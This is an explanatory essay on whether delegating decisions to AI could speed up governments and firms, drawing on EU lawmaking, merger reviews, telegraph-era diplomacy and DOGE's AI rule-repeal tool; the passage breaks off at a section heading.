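# Whether AI delegation could let governments and firms decide at machine speed

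## What the time in a decision is spent on

AI delegation means having an AI system prepare or make a decision on behalf of a person or institution. A ministry that has a language model draft a bill delegates the preparation, while ministers and legislators still decide. A trading firm whose program buys and sells without asking anyone delegates the decision. Interest in both has grown because current systems can draft a statute, compare thousands of pages of evidence or propose contract terms in minutes, while parliaments and large companies commonly take months or years to make a single decision.

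Some people think AI delegation could let institutions decide at machine speed, which means in seconds to days, faster than people could follow the steps as they happen. Others reply that most of the months are spent on disagreement, legally required notice periods and finding someone willing to answer for the result, and that faster drafting would shorten none of these. Both views assume something about where the time goes, and there is a fair amount of evidence on that for laws and mergers. The evidence concerns decisions that people made themselves, so it mainly helps show how much time delegating the preparation could save.

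A decision cycle runs from the moment an institution takes up a question to the moment its decision takes effect. It has four parts. Work time is spent on research, analysis, drafting and checking. Queue time is spent waiting for a busy person or body to reach the file. Required waiting time is the delay that law or procedural rules impose, such as a comment period or the notice before a vote. In bargaining time, people who disagree persuade, trade, build majorities or wait for each other to move. Suppose a town council wants a bus lane. Its engineer needs three weeks to draw the plan, the plan waits a month for the next transport committee meeting, the law gives residents 21 days to object, and the councillors then argue about parking for two months.

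The four parts overlap. An official who writes a compromise text is working and bargaining at once, and other officials may be reading intensively during the weeks covered by a legal deadline. None of the published durations for laws or mergers is broken down into these parts, so dividing them takes some judgement.

### An ordinary law

The European Union publishes some of the best figures on how long legislation takes. Its executive, the European Commission, proposes a law, and then the elected Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers must both adopt the same text. Each is a veto player, a body that must agree before a decision can pass. In its activity report on the 2019–2024 term, the European Parliament put the average time from the Commission's proposal to signature at 20 months, or 24 months excluding files handled under an urgent procedure. These averages exclude the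 Commission's research and drafting before the proposal, as well as the time after signature when member states pass the national laws needed to carry out a directive.

Between those two points, a parliamentary committee writes its report on the proposal while officials from the member states settle the Council's position. Committees can take much less time without any new technology. On the programmes attached to the EU's long-term budget, they took six months on average, down from eleven in the previous budget round. Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet behind closed doors in "trilogues". The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) counts 973 trilogues in the term. Of the term's 415 laws, 118 needed none, and the rest averaged about three each.

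Once negotiators reach a deal, translators and lawyer-linguists prepare the final text in every official language for the vote. Machines do this kind of work well. In January 2024, according to Table.Media's *102 open legislative proposals* (2024), negotiators had until 9 February to settle 102 open files so that the language work could finish before Parliament's last session on 22 to 25 April. That left about ten weeks for the language work, although files surely spent some of that time waiting, since so many would reach the same editors together.

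The EU directive on people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, shows a limit to how much a drafting tool can speed up a decision. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and negotiators reached a deal on 12 December 2023. The deal then failed to win the qualified majority it needed in the Council, which is 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population. Negotiators reached a second deal on 8 February 2024, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 11 March. Redrafting cannot have filled the 90 days between the first deal and the confirmation of the second, most of which presumably went on finding votes.

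In one of the worse cases, the directive on women on company boards was blocked in the Council for ten years before the Council and Parliament agreed on it in June 2022. Negotiators reached provisional deals on the coordination of social security benefits in 2019 and 2021, but the ambassadors rejected both, and the file passed unfinished into the next term. In the budget talks, the Council refused to move on certain points until the heads of government had settled them, and Parliament's committees suspended many negotiations in the meantime. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) calculated that laws that went to a second reading took 39 months on average in each of the last two terms, compared with 17 or 18 months for laws agreed at first reading. Many of these longer procedures spanned an election.

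The urgent files are the best evidence that work is not the main constraint. They averaged 1.7 months, about a fourteenth of the ordinary time, in the same institutions and mostly with the same tools. Part of the difference is selection, because urgent files tend to be crisis measures that most governments already want. The rest comes from what the urgent procedure leaves out. EIPA's *Extraordinary Measures, Simplification, and Political Fragmentation* points out that members of the Parliament have far less room to introduce and negotiate amendments, and that a few people in key positions gain power. The European Ombudsman (2026) examined three cases in which the Commission, citing urgency, skipped steps in its own rules for preparing proposals. Urgent files still require bargaining. On temporary trade measures for Ukraine, negotiators reached a deal on 19 March 2024, but it lacked a qualified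 majority and they needed another round in April.

In the United Kingdom, a bill can take months to pass through Parliament but is debated for only hours of that time. The UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) lists the stages: first reading, second reading, committee, report and third reading in the Commons, similar stages in the Lords, an exchange of amendments between the two houses and finally royal assent. The second reading, which is the main debate on a bill's principles, averaged three hours for government bills in the last parliament, according to PoliticsHome. The Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament, found that only 43 per cent of the government's bills had become law a year into the 2022–23 session, and 61 per cent (34 of 56) by the summer break. Some of the time between debates is used by members to write amendments and by ministers to talk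 to unhappy colleagues. The Society blamed the slow session on political and economic instability and on poor preparation and handling of bills. Better drafting tools would help only with the preparation.

British governments, which control the Commons timetable, can also pass laws very quickly. The Institute for Government, a think tank, cites one law that passed within two days of Parliament's recall and another that took 19 days. In Canada, the average government bill before the pandemic took over 250 days to go from introduction to royal assent, but Feldman and Brandstater (2023) found that some pandemic bills did so in a day.

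The US Constitution requires little waiting before a bill becomes law. The President has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* notes that Congress rarely overrides a veto, so it typically has to accommodate the President's position earlier, in bargaining. A finished bill may also wait for delivery to the White House, and the service's *Presenting Measures to the President for Approval* tabulates these delays for 1989 to 2022. Fixed comment periods matter more for the rules that federal agencies write under such laws.

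### A large merger

On 14 August 2024 Mars, the maker of Snickers and M&M's, announced that it would buy Kellanova, the owner of Pringles. Fortune (2024) reported a price of $83.50 a share, or $35.9 billion including debt, and an expected closing in the first half of 2025. The deal closed on 11 December 2025 (Cleary Gottlieb, *Unconditional Phase II EC Clearance for Mars in $36 Billion Acquisition*, 2025), 484 days after the announcement. That count excludes the two companies' own analysis and price negotiations, which came earlier.

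Reviews by competition authorities, which check whether a merger would let the new company raise prices, determined how long Mars's acquisition of Kellanova took. The companies needed 28 clearances and had 27 of them by late June 2025 (Thompson-Richards, *Mars’ Kellanova Acquisition Awaits European Commission Investigation After Clearing FTC*, 2025). The US Federal Trade Commission had just finished its review, after nearly a year and dozens of interviews. It found no threat to competition (Durbin, *Snack stars are aligning as the FTC clears the $36 billion Mars-Kellanova*, 2025).

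Only the European Commission's decision remained. Several retailers had told it that shoppers might change supermarkets to find the two firms' brands, which would make it hard for a store to refuse a price rise. The Commission opened an in-depth review on 25 June 2025 and had 90 working days, until 31 October, to decide, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). BakeryAndSnacks' *Mars completes Kellanova acquisition in deal set to reshape snacking* (2025) mentions that the Commission then paused the review period, which it can do while it waits for information from the companies. It approved the deal without conditions on 8 December, 38 days after the original deadline, and the companies closed the deal three days later.

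Willkie also gives 16 May 2025 as a date in the case. The Commission's first phase lasts 25 working days, so this was probably when the companies formally filed. If so, nine months passed before any European deadline began to run, which would be ordinary. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), a law firm's tracker of merger investigations, includes two European cases that met the standard deadline of 35 working days but took about 7.8 months from announcement to decision. The European average for 2025 was 11.9 months. The 35 working days made up about a fifth of the time in those two cases, and most of the rest passed before the companies filed.

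In the United States, significant merger investigations averaged 9.9 months in the first half of 2026. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), another law firm's count, gives the same figure. The median was 9.1 months in 2017 and 11.6 in 2025, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review*. Dechert saw reviews speed up after the agencies had cleared a backlog from the previous administration, which is a change in queue time. The Department of Justice has since offered a faster track that cuts work time. Companies first hand over only the documents that might settle the case, and roughly five weeks later the department decides whether to close, narrow or continue the investigation. AI is well suited to reading documents, and such a track could plausibly become the normal one. But a deal can still be challenged after an agency approves it. The department cleared Paramount Skydance's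 purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery after an eight-month investigation, and a coalition of state attorneys general then sued to block it.

### How much faster work shortens the whole

Suppose that a share p of a decision's time goes on tasks that a machine does s times faster, while the rest stays as it was. Then

new time = old time × [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI speeds up work that takes up a share p of a decision's time by a factor of s, that share shrinks to p/s, while the remaining share, 1 − p, stays the same. The decision then takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine.

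Suppose a hypothetical decision takes 400 days, made up of 100 days of work, 40 of queue, 120 of required waiting and 140 of bargaining. Work is a quarter of the total, so p is 0.25. If AI does the work 100 times faster, the decision takes 400 × (0.75 + 0.0025), or 301 days. Infinitely fast work would bring it to 300. Doubling the speed of work cuts the total to 350 days and a tenfold gain cuts it to 310, so fairly modest tools can achieve most of the time that faster work can save.

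To let AI change the other parts as well, divide each part by its own speed-up and add the results.

| What changes | Work | Queue | Required waiting | Bargaining | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | 120 | 140 | 400 |
| Work goes 100 times faster | 1 | 40 | 120 | 140 | 301 |
| Queue also falls to a quarter | 1 | 10 | 120 | 140 | 271 |
| Bargaining also falls by half | 1 | 10 | 120 | 70 | 201 |
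| Work goes 100 times faster, but the queue doubles | 1 | 80 | 120 | 140 | 341 |

AI could shorten or lengthen queues. An assistant that sorts files and condenses each into a page lets a minister clear them sooner. But if AI lets every department draft 100 times faster, the minister also receives many more files. Human review means that a person examines a machine's output with the time, knowledge and power to change or reject it, and that person reads no faster than before. In the example, a 139-day queue would cancel the entire saving.

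Bargaining takes the most time here and is the hardest part to predict. AI could work out what a proposal would cost each member state, suggest compromise wordings and shorten the wait between an offer and a reply. In the platform-work case, a better forecast in early December might have shown negotiators that they lacked the votes, but it would not have won them those votes. AI should save real time when parties delay because they do not understand each other's positions. Exchanging texts faster would help little when one side delays because the delay suits it.

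Required waiting takes at least 120 days however fast everything else goes, so no decision with such a wait can run at machine speed unless someone first changes the rule. Legislators chose many of these periods with slow human work in mind. The 90 working days of a European merger review are largely time for officials to read and analyse, and if machines did the reading, the EU could shorten the period by law. This suggests that p is larger in the long run than it looks today. The case for shortening is weaker for periods that exist so that outsiders can notice a proposal and object to it, because faster drafting inside the ministry gives outsiders no extra time.

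The formula also assumes that the parts of a decision happen one after another, but in practice they overlap. Mars's 28 reviews ran side by side. If the Federal Trade Commission had finished in a week instead of ten months, the deal would still have closed in December 2025, because the European review ended last. Speeding up one step shortens a decision only if the other steps are waiting for it, so the formula overestimates the time saved when steps overlap.

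### Fast and slow firms

Companies usually face no statutory waiting period, and one person has the authority to end an argument, so work time might be expected to make up more of a decision there. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, disagreed with older management literature, which held that quick decisions come from doing less work, with less information, fewer options and fewer people. In 1984 and 1985 her group interviewed every member of the top team at eight microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees. They reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to launch a product, form an alliance or change strategy, by asking each executive separately what happened and when. They timed each decision from the first deliberate step, for example scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act.

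Four firms decided in one and a half to four months, and the other four took six to eighteen. Eisenhardt reports averages of 2.8 months for the fast firms and 14 for the slow ones. The ten durations in her table average 2.4 and 12 months, but by either set of averages the slow firms took five times as long.

The fast teams used as much information as the slow ones, and often more, but of a different kind. They followed bookings, cash, stock and engineering milestones daily or weekly, so much of the analysis already existed when a question came up. One slow firm spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. The fast teams also compared several options at once, which gave them something to fall back on. The slow firm Presidential (all the names are pseudonyms) spent nine months exploring a single product option, and when that fell through, it needed five more to find another. Chief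 executives at the fast firms also relied on one or two experienced advisers, and the teams settled budgets and schedules together with the main decision.

Neither the amount of disagreement nor the chief executive's power predicted how fast a team decided. Alpha's autocratic chief executive worked alone on one product idea for most of a year, and the whole team then rejected it. How a team ended its disagreements mattered a lot. In all four fast firms, the executives tried to agree, and if they could not, the chief executive chose after hearing everyone. At Presidential, one executive recalled, "operating by consensus essentially gave everyone veto power", and the matter was settled only after several opponents had left the company.

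AI software can now readily supply live figures and several worked-out options, and Eisenhardt's findings suggest that a firm that always had them would decide sooner and with more analysis. But much of the slow firms' delay was bargaining that nobody had the job of ending, and better information would not change that.

The study is weak evidence about other settings. It covers eight small firms in one industry, which Eisenhardt calls an extreme situation, and she drew her propositions from the same cases that support them. The fast firms did better afterwards, but she describes that evidence as tenuous, and slow decisions may as easily be a result of a firm's trouble as its cause. Shepherd (2020) found relatively few studies of strategic decision speed, with conflicting results, and called the effect of speed on decision quality an unanswered question.

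The findings on information probably apply to governments better than the one on conflict. A ministry can keep live figures and compare options side by side as well as a computer maker can, but it seldom has anyone in the position of Forefront's chief executive, who let the heads of department talk and then, in his words, would "pull the trigger". The Council of the EU decides by qualified majority instead, and on the platform-work directive it took three months to assemble one after the negotiators thought they were done.

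## The telegraph and the speed of government, from the 1840s to the 1963 hotline

The electric telegraph made one step in many decisions, sending messages, almost instant. Samuel Morse sent a message from Washington to Baltimore in 1844, and over the following decades the time governments needed to reach one another fell from weeks or months to less than a day. When governments are in dispute, message delays lengthen bargaining because neither side can act until it hears from the other. Faster drafting does little to shorten bargaining, so the telegraph offers evidence about a part of decision-making that is otherwise hard to study.

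In *Under the Wire*, the best-known account of how cables changed diplomacy, the historian David Paull Nickles (2003) argued that they moved decisions from ambassadors to foreign ministries. He also argued that as disputes sped up, statesmen made more emotional decisions and an often warlike public gained more influence over them. Steury (2004), in a review also titled *Under the Wire*, adds that before the telegraph the public had usually formed its opinion only after a crisis was over. Diplomats later looked back on the weeks that the telegraph had eliminated as a time when governments could explore alternatives and tempers could cool.

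### The Trent affair, 1861

On 8 November 1861, in the first year of the American Civil War, Captain Charles Wilkes of the US Navy stopped a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and took off two Confederate envoys bound for Europe. He acted without orders. Northern newspapers celebrated, and Congress voted him its thanks. In Britain the public and much of the press took the seizure as an insult to the flag.

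The British cabinet demanded the envoys' release and an apology, and began preparing to send troops to Canada. The foreign secretary, Lord Russell, gave the Americans seven days to answer (E. D. Adams, *Great Britain and the American Civil War*, 1925). By 27 December the American government had agreed to give the men up.

| Stage | Dates in 1861 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| News of the seizure travels to London | 8 to 27 November | 19 |
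| The British cabinet decides and drafts its demand | 27 November to 1 December | 4 |
| The demand travels to Washington | 1 to 18 December | 17 |
| The American government decides | 18 to 27 December | 9 |

Travel took 36 of the 49 days because no Atlantic cable was working. One had worked for three weeks in 1858 before failing. On land the telegraph was already in ordinary use. Wilkes wired Washington when he reached Virginia, and Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, got the news by telegram while visiting a ruined castle in Yorkshire, according to Whitridge's *The Trent Affair, 1861*. With a working cable, the two governments could perhaps have finished the exchange in two weeks.

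Many people thought it lucky that Britain and the United States had no cable between them. The British had to wait at least three weeks for a first American reaction to their demand, and E. D. Adams argues that this gave ministers time to work out what they wanted. On 16 December Russell wrote to the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, that if the Americans sent a reasoned refusal, Britain should ask once more before fighting. Four days later he was planning to call Parliament for 6 February if the answer was no. By the third week of December, many American newspapers had changed their tone and were preparing their readers for the envoys' release. Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, often said in later years that a cable would have made war impossible to avoid.

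Lyons gave a different explanation at the time, writing on 31 December 1861 that the real cause of the American retreat was Britain's military preparations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Trent Affair* also counts slow news as one reason the crisis ended, but ranks both governments' fear of the cost of war higher. The two explanations are compatible. Britain shipped about 11,000 troops during December, and a demand that arrived by cable on 30 November would not have had that force behind it, so the delay may have helped both by calming people down and by making the threat believable.

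Slow mail also kept good news from London. The American secretary of state, William Seward, wrote to Charles Francis Adams at the end of November that Wilkes had acted without instructions. Adams had not received the letter when Russell questioned him on 29 November, and the first report of Wilkes's own statement reached London on 2 December, a day after the demand had left. Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, was therefore guessing when he had the draft changed to express the hope that the captain had acted without orders. The change gave Abraham Lincoln's government a way to back down. With a transatlantic cable, the cabinet would have known that Wilkes had no orders before it drafted the demand.

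Slow news did harm in June 1812. Congress declared war on Britain in the same week that the British government announced it would withdraw the trade restrictions Americans most resented, and neither government knew what the other had done.

### July 1914

By 1914 telegraph lines connected every European capital. A Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and a week later most of the great powers were at war. People often cite this month as the case where messages moved too fast for the people sending them to keep up.

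The first 25 days of the July Crisis of 1914 were slow, and the telegraph had little to do with it. When the ministers met in Vienna on 7 July, István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, refused to go to war without first making demands of Serbia, and he could effectively veto the decision. After hours of argument, according to OUPblog, the ministers agreed to demands so harsh that Serbia would almost certainly refuse them. Officials began drafting the next day. The text was essentially ready on 12 July, according to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy*.

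The Austrians then held back the ultimatum for eleven days because the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was about to visit St Petersburg, and they did not want French and Russian leaders to plan a response face to face. They delivered it at six in the evening on 23 July, as the visit ended. Poincaré and his prime minister spent the next days on a battleship with unreliable radio, as Advance's *Telegram That Opened the Butchery of the Century* recounts. Serbia had 48 hours to answer, and its prime minister was away campaigning in an election.

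Serbia replied on 25 July, and Austria-Hungary declared war by telegram three days later. On 29 and 30 July the German emperor and the Russian tsar sent each other telegrams that crossed and caused confusion. CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014) blames the failure of diplomacy mainly on diplomats who were used to a slower pace and could not cope with the volume and speed of messages.

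Historians have good reasons to doubt this. Steury points out that Austria-Hungary needed more than three weeks to issue its ultimatum, and concludes that speed was not the issue. Herwig, in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, argues that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately, based on calculations of power. The political scientist Jack Levy thinks war was already likely on the day of the assassination because of the alliances and the leaders' interests, though he adds that the leaders' room for manoeuvre shrank as the crisis went on.

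These objections are convincing for the weeks before 23 July but less so for the week after. A 48-hour limit would have been pointless in 1814, when a Serbian government could not have consulted St Petersburg and heard back in that time. The telegraph made such a short limit workable, and anyone who wanted to mediate had to do so within it. But the Austrians chose the limit and refused to extend it because they wanted to avoid another compromise. Faster messages probably made it easier for a government to keep a crisis short if it wanted to.

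The outbreak of the Franco-Prussian War in 1870 fits Nickles's argument better. On 12 July a German prince gave up his claim to the Spanish throne, as France had demanded. The French government then told its ambassador to get a promise from the king of Prussia that the claim would never be renewed, and the king refused. Otto von Bismarck, his chief minister, gave the newspapers a shorter, ruder version of the king's telegram about the meeting. France declared war a week after the prince's withdrawal. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* suggests that the older, slower procedures might, with some luck, still have settled the dispute.

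### From envoys to capitals

Slow mail left envoys to make some decisions without instructions. Letters between Washington and its envoys in Europe could take four weeks or more, according to the State Department's *The Trent Affair*. British envoys in Japan were even more isolated, and *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century* describes how events often forced them to make important policy decisions on their own.

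Colonial governors had the same freedom and sometimes abused it. In December 1878 Bartle Frere, the British high commissioner in southern Africa, sent the Zulu king an ultimatum that led to war, although ministers in London had told him they wanted to avoid war. No telegraph cable reached South Africa yet. A month earlier the colonial secretary, Michael Hicks Beach, had complained that he could not control Frere without a telegraph and might not be able to even with one.

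Once a telegraph cable arrived, ministers could send instructions more often and ask for more reports, and the important decisions moved to the foreign ministry. Palmerston greeted his first diplomatic telegram with "By God, this is the end of diplomacy!", according to a story Spokojny (2023) retells in a review of David Lindsey's book *Delegated Diplomacy*. That was an exaggeration, and Nickles concluded that telegraphy did not always deprive diplomats of their autonomy, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Under the Wire*. Steury goes further and suspects that the new constraints were more annoying than real, since most governments would still hesitate to ignore a senior ambassador.

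Moving decisions to the capital did not always save time. Every question that an ambassador had once settled alone could now go to a minister who was also hearing from all the other embassies. Staff also had to write, encode and encipher each outgoing message, and decipher and decode each incoming one. Steury says this workload turned diplomacy from a career that left time for golf into one that more than filled the day. Operators sent telegrams one letter or number at a time, and texts arrived garbled. When the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, cabled an offer of alliance to Mexico in 1917, his own embassy in Washington had trouble deciphering it. British intelligence, which was reading the cable traffic, probably had a better copy.

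Cost also slowed diplomatic messages. In November 1866 Seward sent his first enciphered telegram to France over the new Atlantic cable and was horrified by the bill of $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. Prices later fell, but officials still had orders to be frugal. On 13 July 1914 Frank Mallett, the American vice-consul general in Budapest, sent Washington his warning of war by letter to save money. It arrived on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

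Long negotiations remained slow even with the telegraph. The Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907, which settled the two empires' rivalry in Asia, took up the British ambassador in St Petersburg's whole attention for 15 months, according to E-International Relations' *The Long March to Peace*. Throughout that time, he could have had an answer from London within a day. Harold Nicolson, the ambassador's son and also a diplomat, thought the lack of public pressure helped because it left time for careful drafting.

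The telegraph cut the time each side in a negotiation spent waiting for the other's messages to arrive. It added to work time and probably lengthened queues in the capital. The time people spent disagreeing seems to have changed little. AI systems differ from the telegraph most in their effect on work time. A cable carried what officials had already decided and written, and created extra tasks for clerks. A language model can write the message, translate it and condense the replies, so it could remove much of the labour that cables added. The history of the telegraph offers no evidence on how much decisions speed up when that labour disappears.

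The telegraph also led governments to delegate fewer decisions. Before the cable, a government gave its ambassador a mandate, with limits and goals set in advance, and then had to trust him. With a cable, it could send new instructions at each turn. An AI agent that negotiates within limits set by its owner works more like an ambassador in 1850. People who worry that such an agent will commit its owner to something unwanted have the problem Hicks Beach had with Frere, except that they can send the agent new instructions at any moment if they are watching.

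### Cotton merchants after 1866

Private firms used the same cables, and the effect of faster news on them is much easier to measure. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) studies the cotton trade between New York and Liverpool in the year before and the year after the first lasting Atlantic cable opened on 28 July 1866. Merchants bought cotton in New York and shipped it for sale to British mills before they knew what price it would fetch on arrival. Steinwender collected daily prices, shipments and freight costs for 604 working days from newspapers, which also reported how old the latest foreign news was.

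Before the transatlantic cable, New York traders learned Liverpool's prices when a steamship came in. *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (LSE Business Review, 2018) describes a rise in Liverpool demand that moved New York prices only when a ship brought the news on 9 October 1865. Merchants then shipped an unusually large quantity.

| | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
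| Average age of news, working days | 10.03 | 1.31 |
| Average price gap, pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Average exports to Liverpool, bales | 460 | 632 |

The price gap between the two cities fell by 35 per cent, and its variance, a measure of how much it swings from day to day, fell by 93 per cent. Steinwender estimates that the gain in efficiency was worth 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports, even though the cotton still crossed by ship no faster than before. About three-quarters of the gain came from sending cotton in the weeks when the mills wanted it, and the rest from a larger volume of trade.

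Comparing two years could mislead, especially so soon after the Civil War, when the harvest was about half its pre-war size. Steinwender therefore also looked at changes in the speed of news within each year. Bad weather delayed some steamships before the cable opened, and the cable sometimes broke afterwards. In both periods, price differences were larger when the news was older, which makes it hard to attribute the result to the recovery from the war. The timing of the cable was also close to accidental, since four earlier attempts over nearly ten years had failed and few people expected the fifth to work. Her figures cover one product on one route and measure prices and shipments, not how long merchants took to decide.

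Merchants acted on the news almost as soon as they had it. A merchant who saw a high Liverpool price could buy that day without asking anyone, and if he waited, a competitor would buy first. A foreign minister with equally recent news still had to persuade a cabinet, and in 1914 an emperor or the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, as well. This is probably why cables changed the cotton trade so much more than they changed treaties. Steinwender suggests that better demand forecasts could bring firms similar gains today, and that the forecasts would be worth more if transport were also faster.

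### The missile crisis and the hotline

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Nearly a century after the Atlantic cable, official messages between the two governments still took about six hours to deliver. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took almost twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. A second letter with harder terms arrived before the Americans had answered the first.

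That December the United States put forward a working paper on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) traces the hotline agreement to that paper. Kennedy argued that a direct link would help both sides avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings". The American government wanted to keep the link for emergencies, particularly military crises moving too fast for normal consultation.

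The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It connected teletype machines, which print typed messages, over a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. There was no red telephone like the one shown in films. A typed message gives the other side time to translate it and take advice before answering, which a phone call would not.

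Kennedy's case for speed seems to be the opposite of what Lyons believed about the *Trent*, perhaps because armed forces could move faster by 1962. In 1861 troops crossed the Atlantic at about the same speed as letters, so little could go wrong while a letter was at sea. In 1962 ships, aircraft and missile crews kept acting during the hours when the two leaders could not reach each other. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane while each government was still working out what the other was offering.

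The hotline sped up only the messages between Washington and Moscow. Kennedy saw the photographs of the missiles on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade on 22 October, after his advisers had argued for days over whether to bomb the sites instead. In December he said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. He had six days because the Soviet government did not know he had seen the photographs.

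## United States agencies using AI to write federal regulations

Language models can take over paperwork, and since 2025 parts of the US government have tried to use them to write federal regulations and, more often, to repeal them. A regulation, or rule, fills in the details of a law passed by Congress, and people must obey it as they would the law. Rules are a good place to look for time savings from AI because agencies write a great deal to justify each one and the lengths of the main waits in the process are fairly well known.

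### How an agency makes a rule

An agency first decides that it needs a rule, gathers evidence and compares options. Its staff then draft a proposal, which includes the legal text and a preamble explaining the reasons for it. If the rule is significant, for example because it would affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, the agency sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in the White House. OIRA has traditionally had up to 90 days to check that the rule fits the president's priorities and does not conflict with other agencies' plans. The agency then publishes the proposal and invites public comments. After reading them, staff revise the rule or explain why they have not, and OIRA reviews the final version.

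A final rule generally can't take effect until at least 30 days after the agency publishes it. For a major rule, broadly one with a $100 million effect, the wait is 60 days, which gives Congress time to overturn it. Opponents can also sue, and a court may throw the rule out. To repeal a rule, an agency generally has to write a new one and go through the same steps, which typically takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025).

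GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) is a rare attempt to measure how long rulemaking takes from start to finish. GAO, the audit office of Congress, randomly chose 16 major or otherwise significant rules that agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008, and counted from each agency's best estimate of when work on the rule began. The rules took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, averaged just over one year, and four from the Department of Transportation averaged just over three. Rules from the Environmental Protection Agency averaged five and a half years, and those from the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven.

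For most of the 16 rules, at least half the time passed before the agency published a proposal, so faster drafting would help in the longer part of the process. But GAO could not tell how much of that time staff spent working on the rules, because the agencies kept almost no records of staff hours. Rules also stalled when managers moved staff to other priorities, and each layer of review added time. OIRA's reviews led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules it examined, so some of the review time was probably bargaining between the agency and the White House.

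GAO's sixteen rules are too few to represent all federal rules. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes a study by Yackee and Yackee of 14,495 rules that agencies began between 1988 and 2006. They estimated that agencies finished most of them well within two years. GAO's four-year figure is better read as the time a hard or important rule takes.

Agencies also delay some rules deliberately. Potter, in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, argues that they speed up some rules and hold back others to give the president, Congress or the courts less chance to interfere. Faster drafting would not help an agency that is waiting for better political conditions.

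### The DOGE tool of 2025

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led early in President Trump's second term. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a DOGE presentation about an AI tool for repealing regulations. DOGE planned to run about 200,000 federal rules through the tool and delete half of them by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*.

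The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was one of two pilot agencies. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* describes HUD's procedure for using SweetREX, which seems to be the same tool or a closely related one. The software analysed each regulation and recommended keeping it or deleting all or part of it. Lawyers were to review the recommendations, and staff would make the final decision.

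Under instructions that HUD (2026) released after a freedom-of-information request, staff marked in a spreadsheet whether they agreed with the software. Anyone who disagreed had to explain why, and the explanation would be used in drafting the published notice. DOGE called elimination "the default case". Agreeing therefore took less effort than objecting, which makes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, more likely.

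DOGE assumed that repealing one section of a regulation takes 30 hours of a lawyer's time and six of a policy analyst's. The tool would cut those 36 hours to 2.4, a saving of 93 per cent. According to the presentation, it had already helped HUD reach decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks and had written all of the repeals at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders. The HUD figure cannot confirm the 93 per cent saving, because the 36 hours were supposed to cover the whole rulemaking process and HUD's staff had only decided which sections to keep and which to propose deleting.

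In *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, Mike Silver checks DOGE's 36-hour baseline against his own experience. He worked at the CFPB for more than 12 years and helped write a 2013 rule that stops lenders from tying a loan officer's pay to the interest rate on the loan. Seven lawyers and economists worked on the rule nearly full-time for over a year, or roughly 14,000 hours. Silver accepts that a much smaller team could repeal it. But the underlying statute is much stricter than the rule and would apply automatically once the rule was gone, so the team would have to work out how to deal with that. Even a tenth of the original hours would be almost 40 times DOGE's figure.

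FedScoop interprets the 36 hours differently, as the time people would need to review more than 100,000 public comments. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that this estimate was also "wildly incorrect", because reviewing comments often took weeks even for rules the department was rushing. On either interpretation, DOGE's estimate of the human effort looks far too low. Silver's correction implies that the task is harder, but also that AI could save more hours.

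DOGE's own figures imply that the tool would save 33.6 hours per repeal, or about four working days in a process that typically takes a year. The larger expected gain was that the same staff could work on many more repeals at once. Those repeals would then reach OIRA together and lengthen its queue.

In February 2026, Ascher and Lewis noted in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the expected wave of repeals had still not appeared. OIRA and its parent office carried out 449 reviews in 2025, down from 554 the year before, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. A person familiar with the HUD documents told FedScoop that the documents do not show whether the department has written or repealed any rule on the tool's advice.

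### The Transportation Department's Gemini plan

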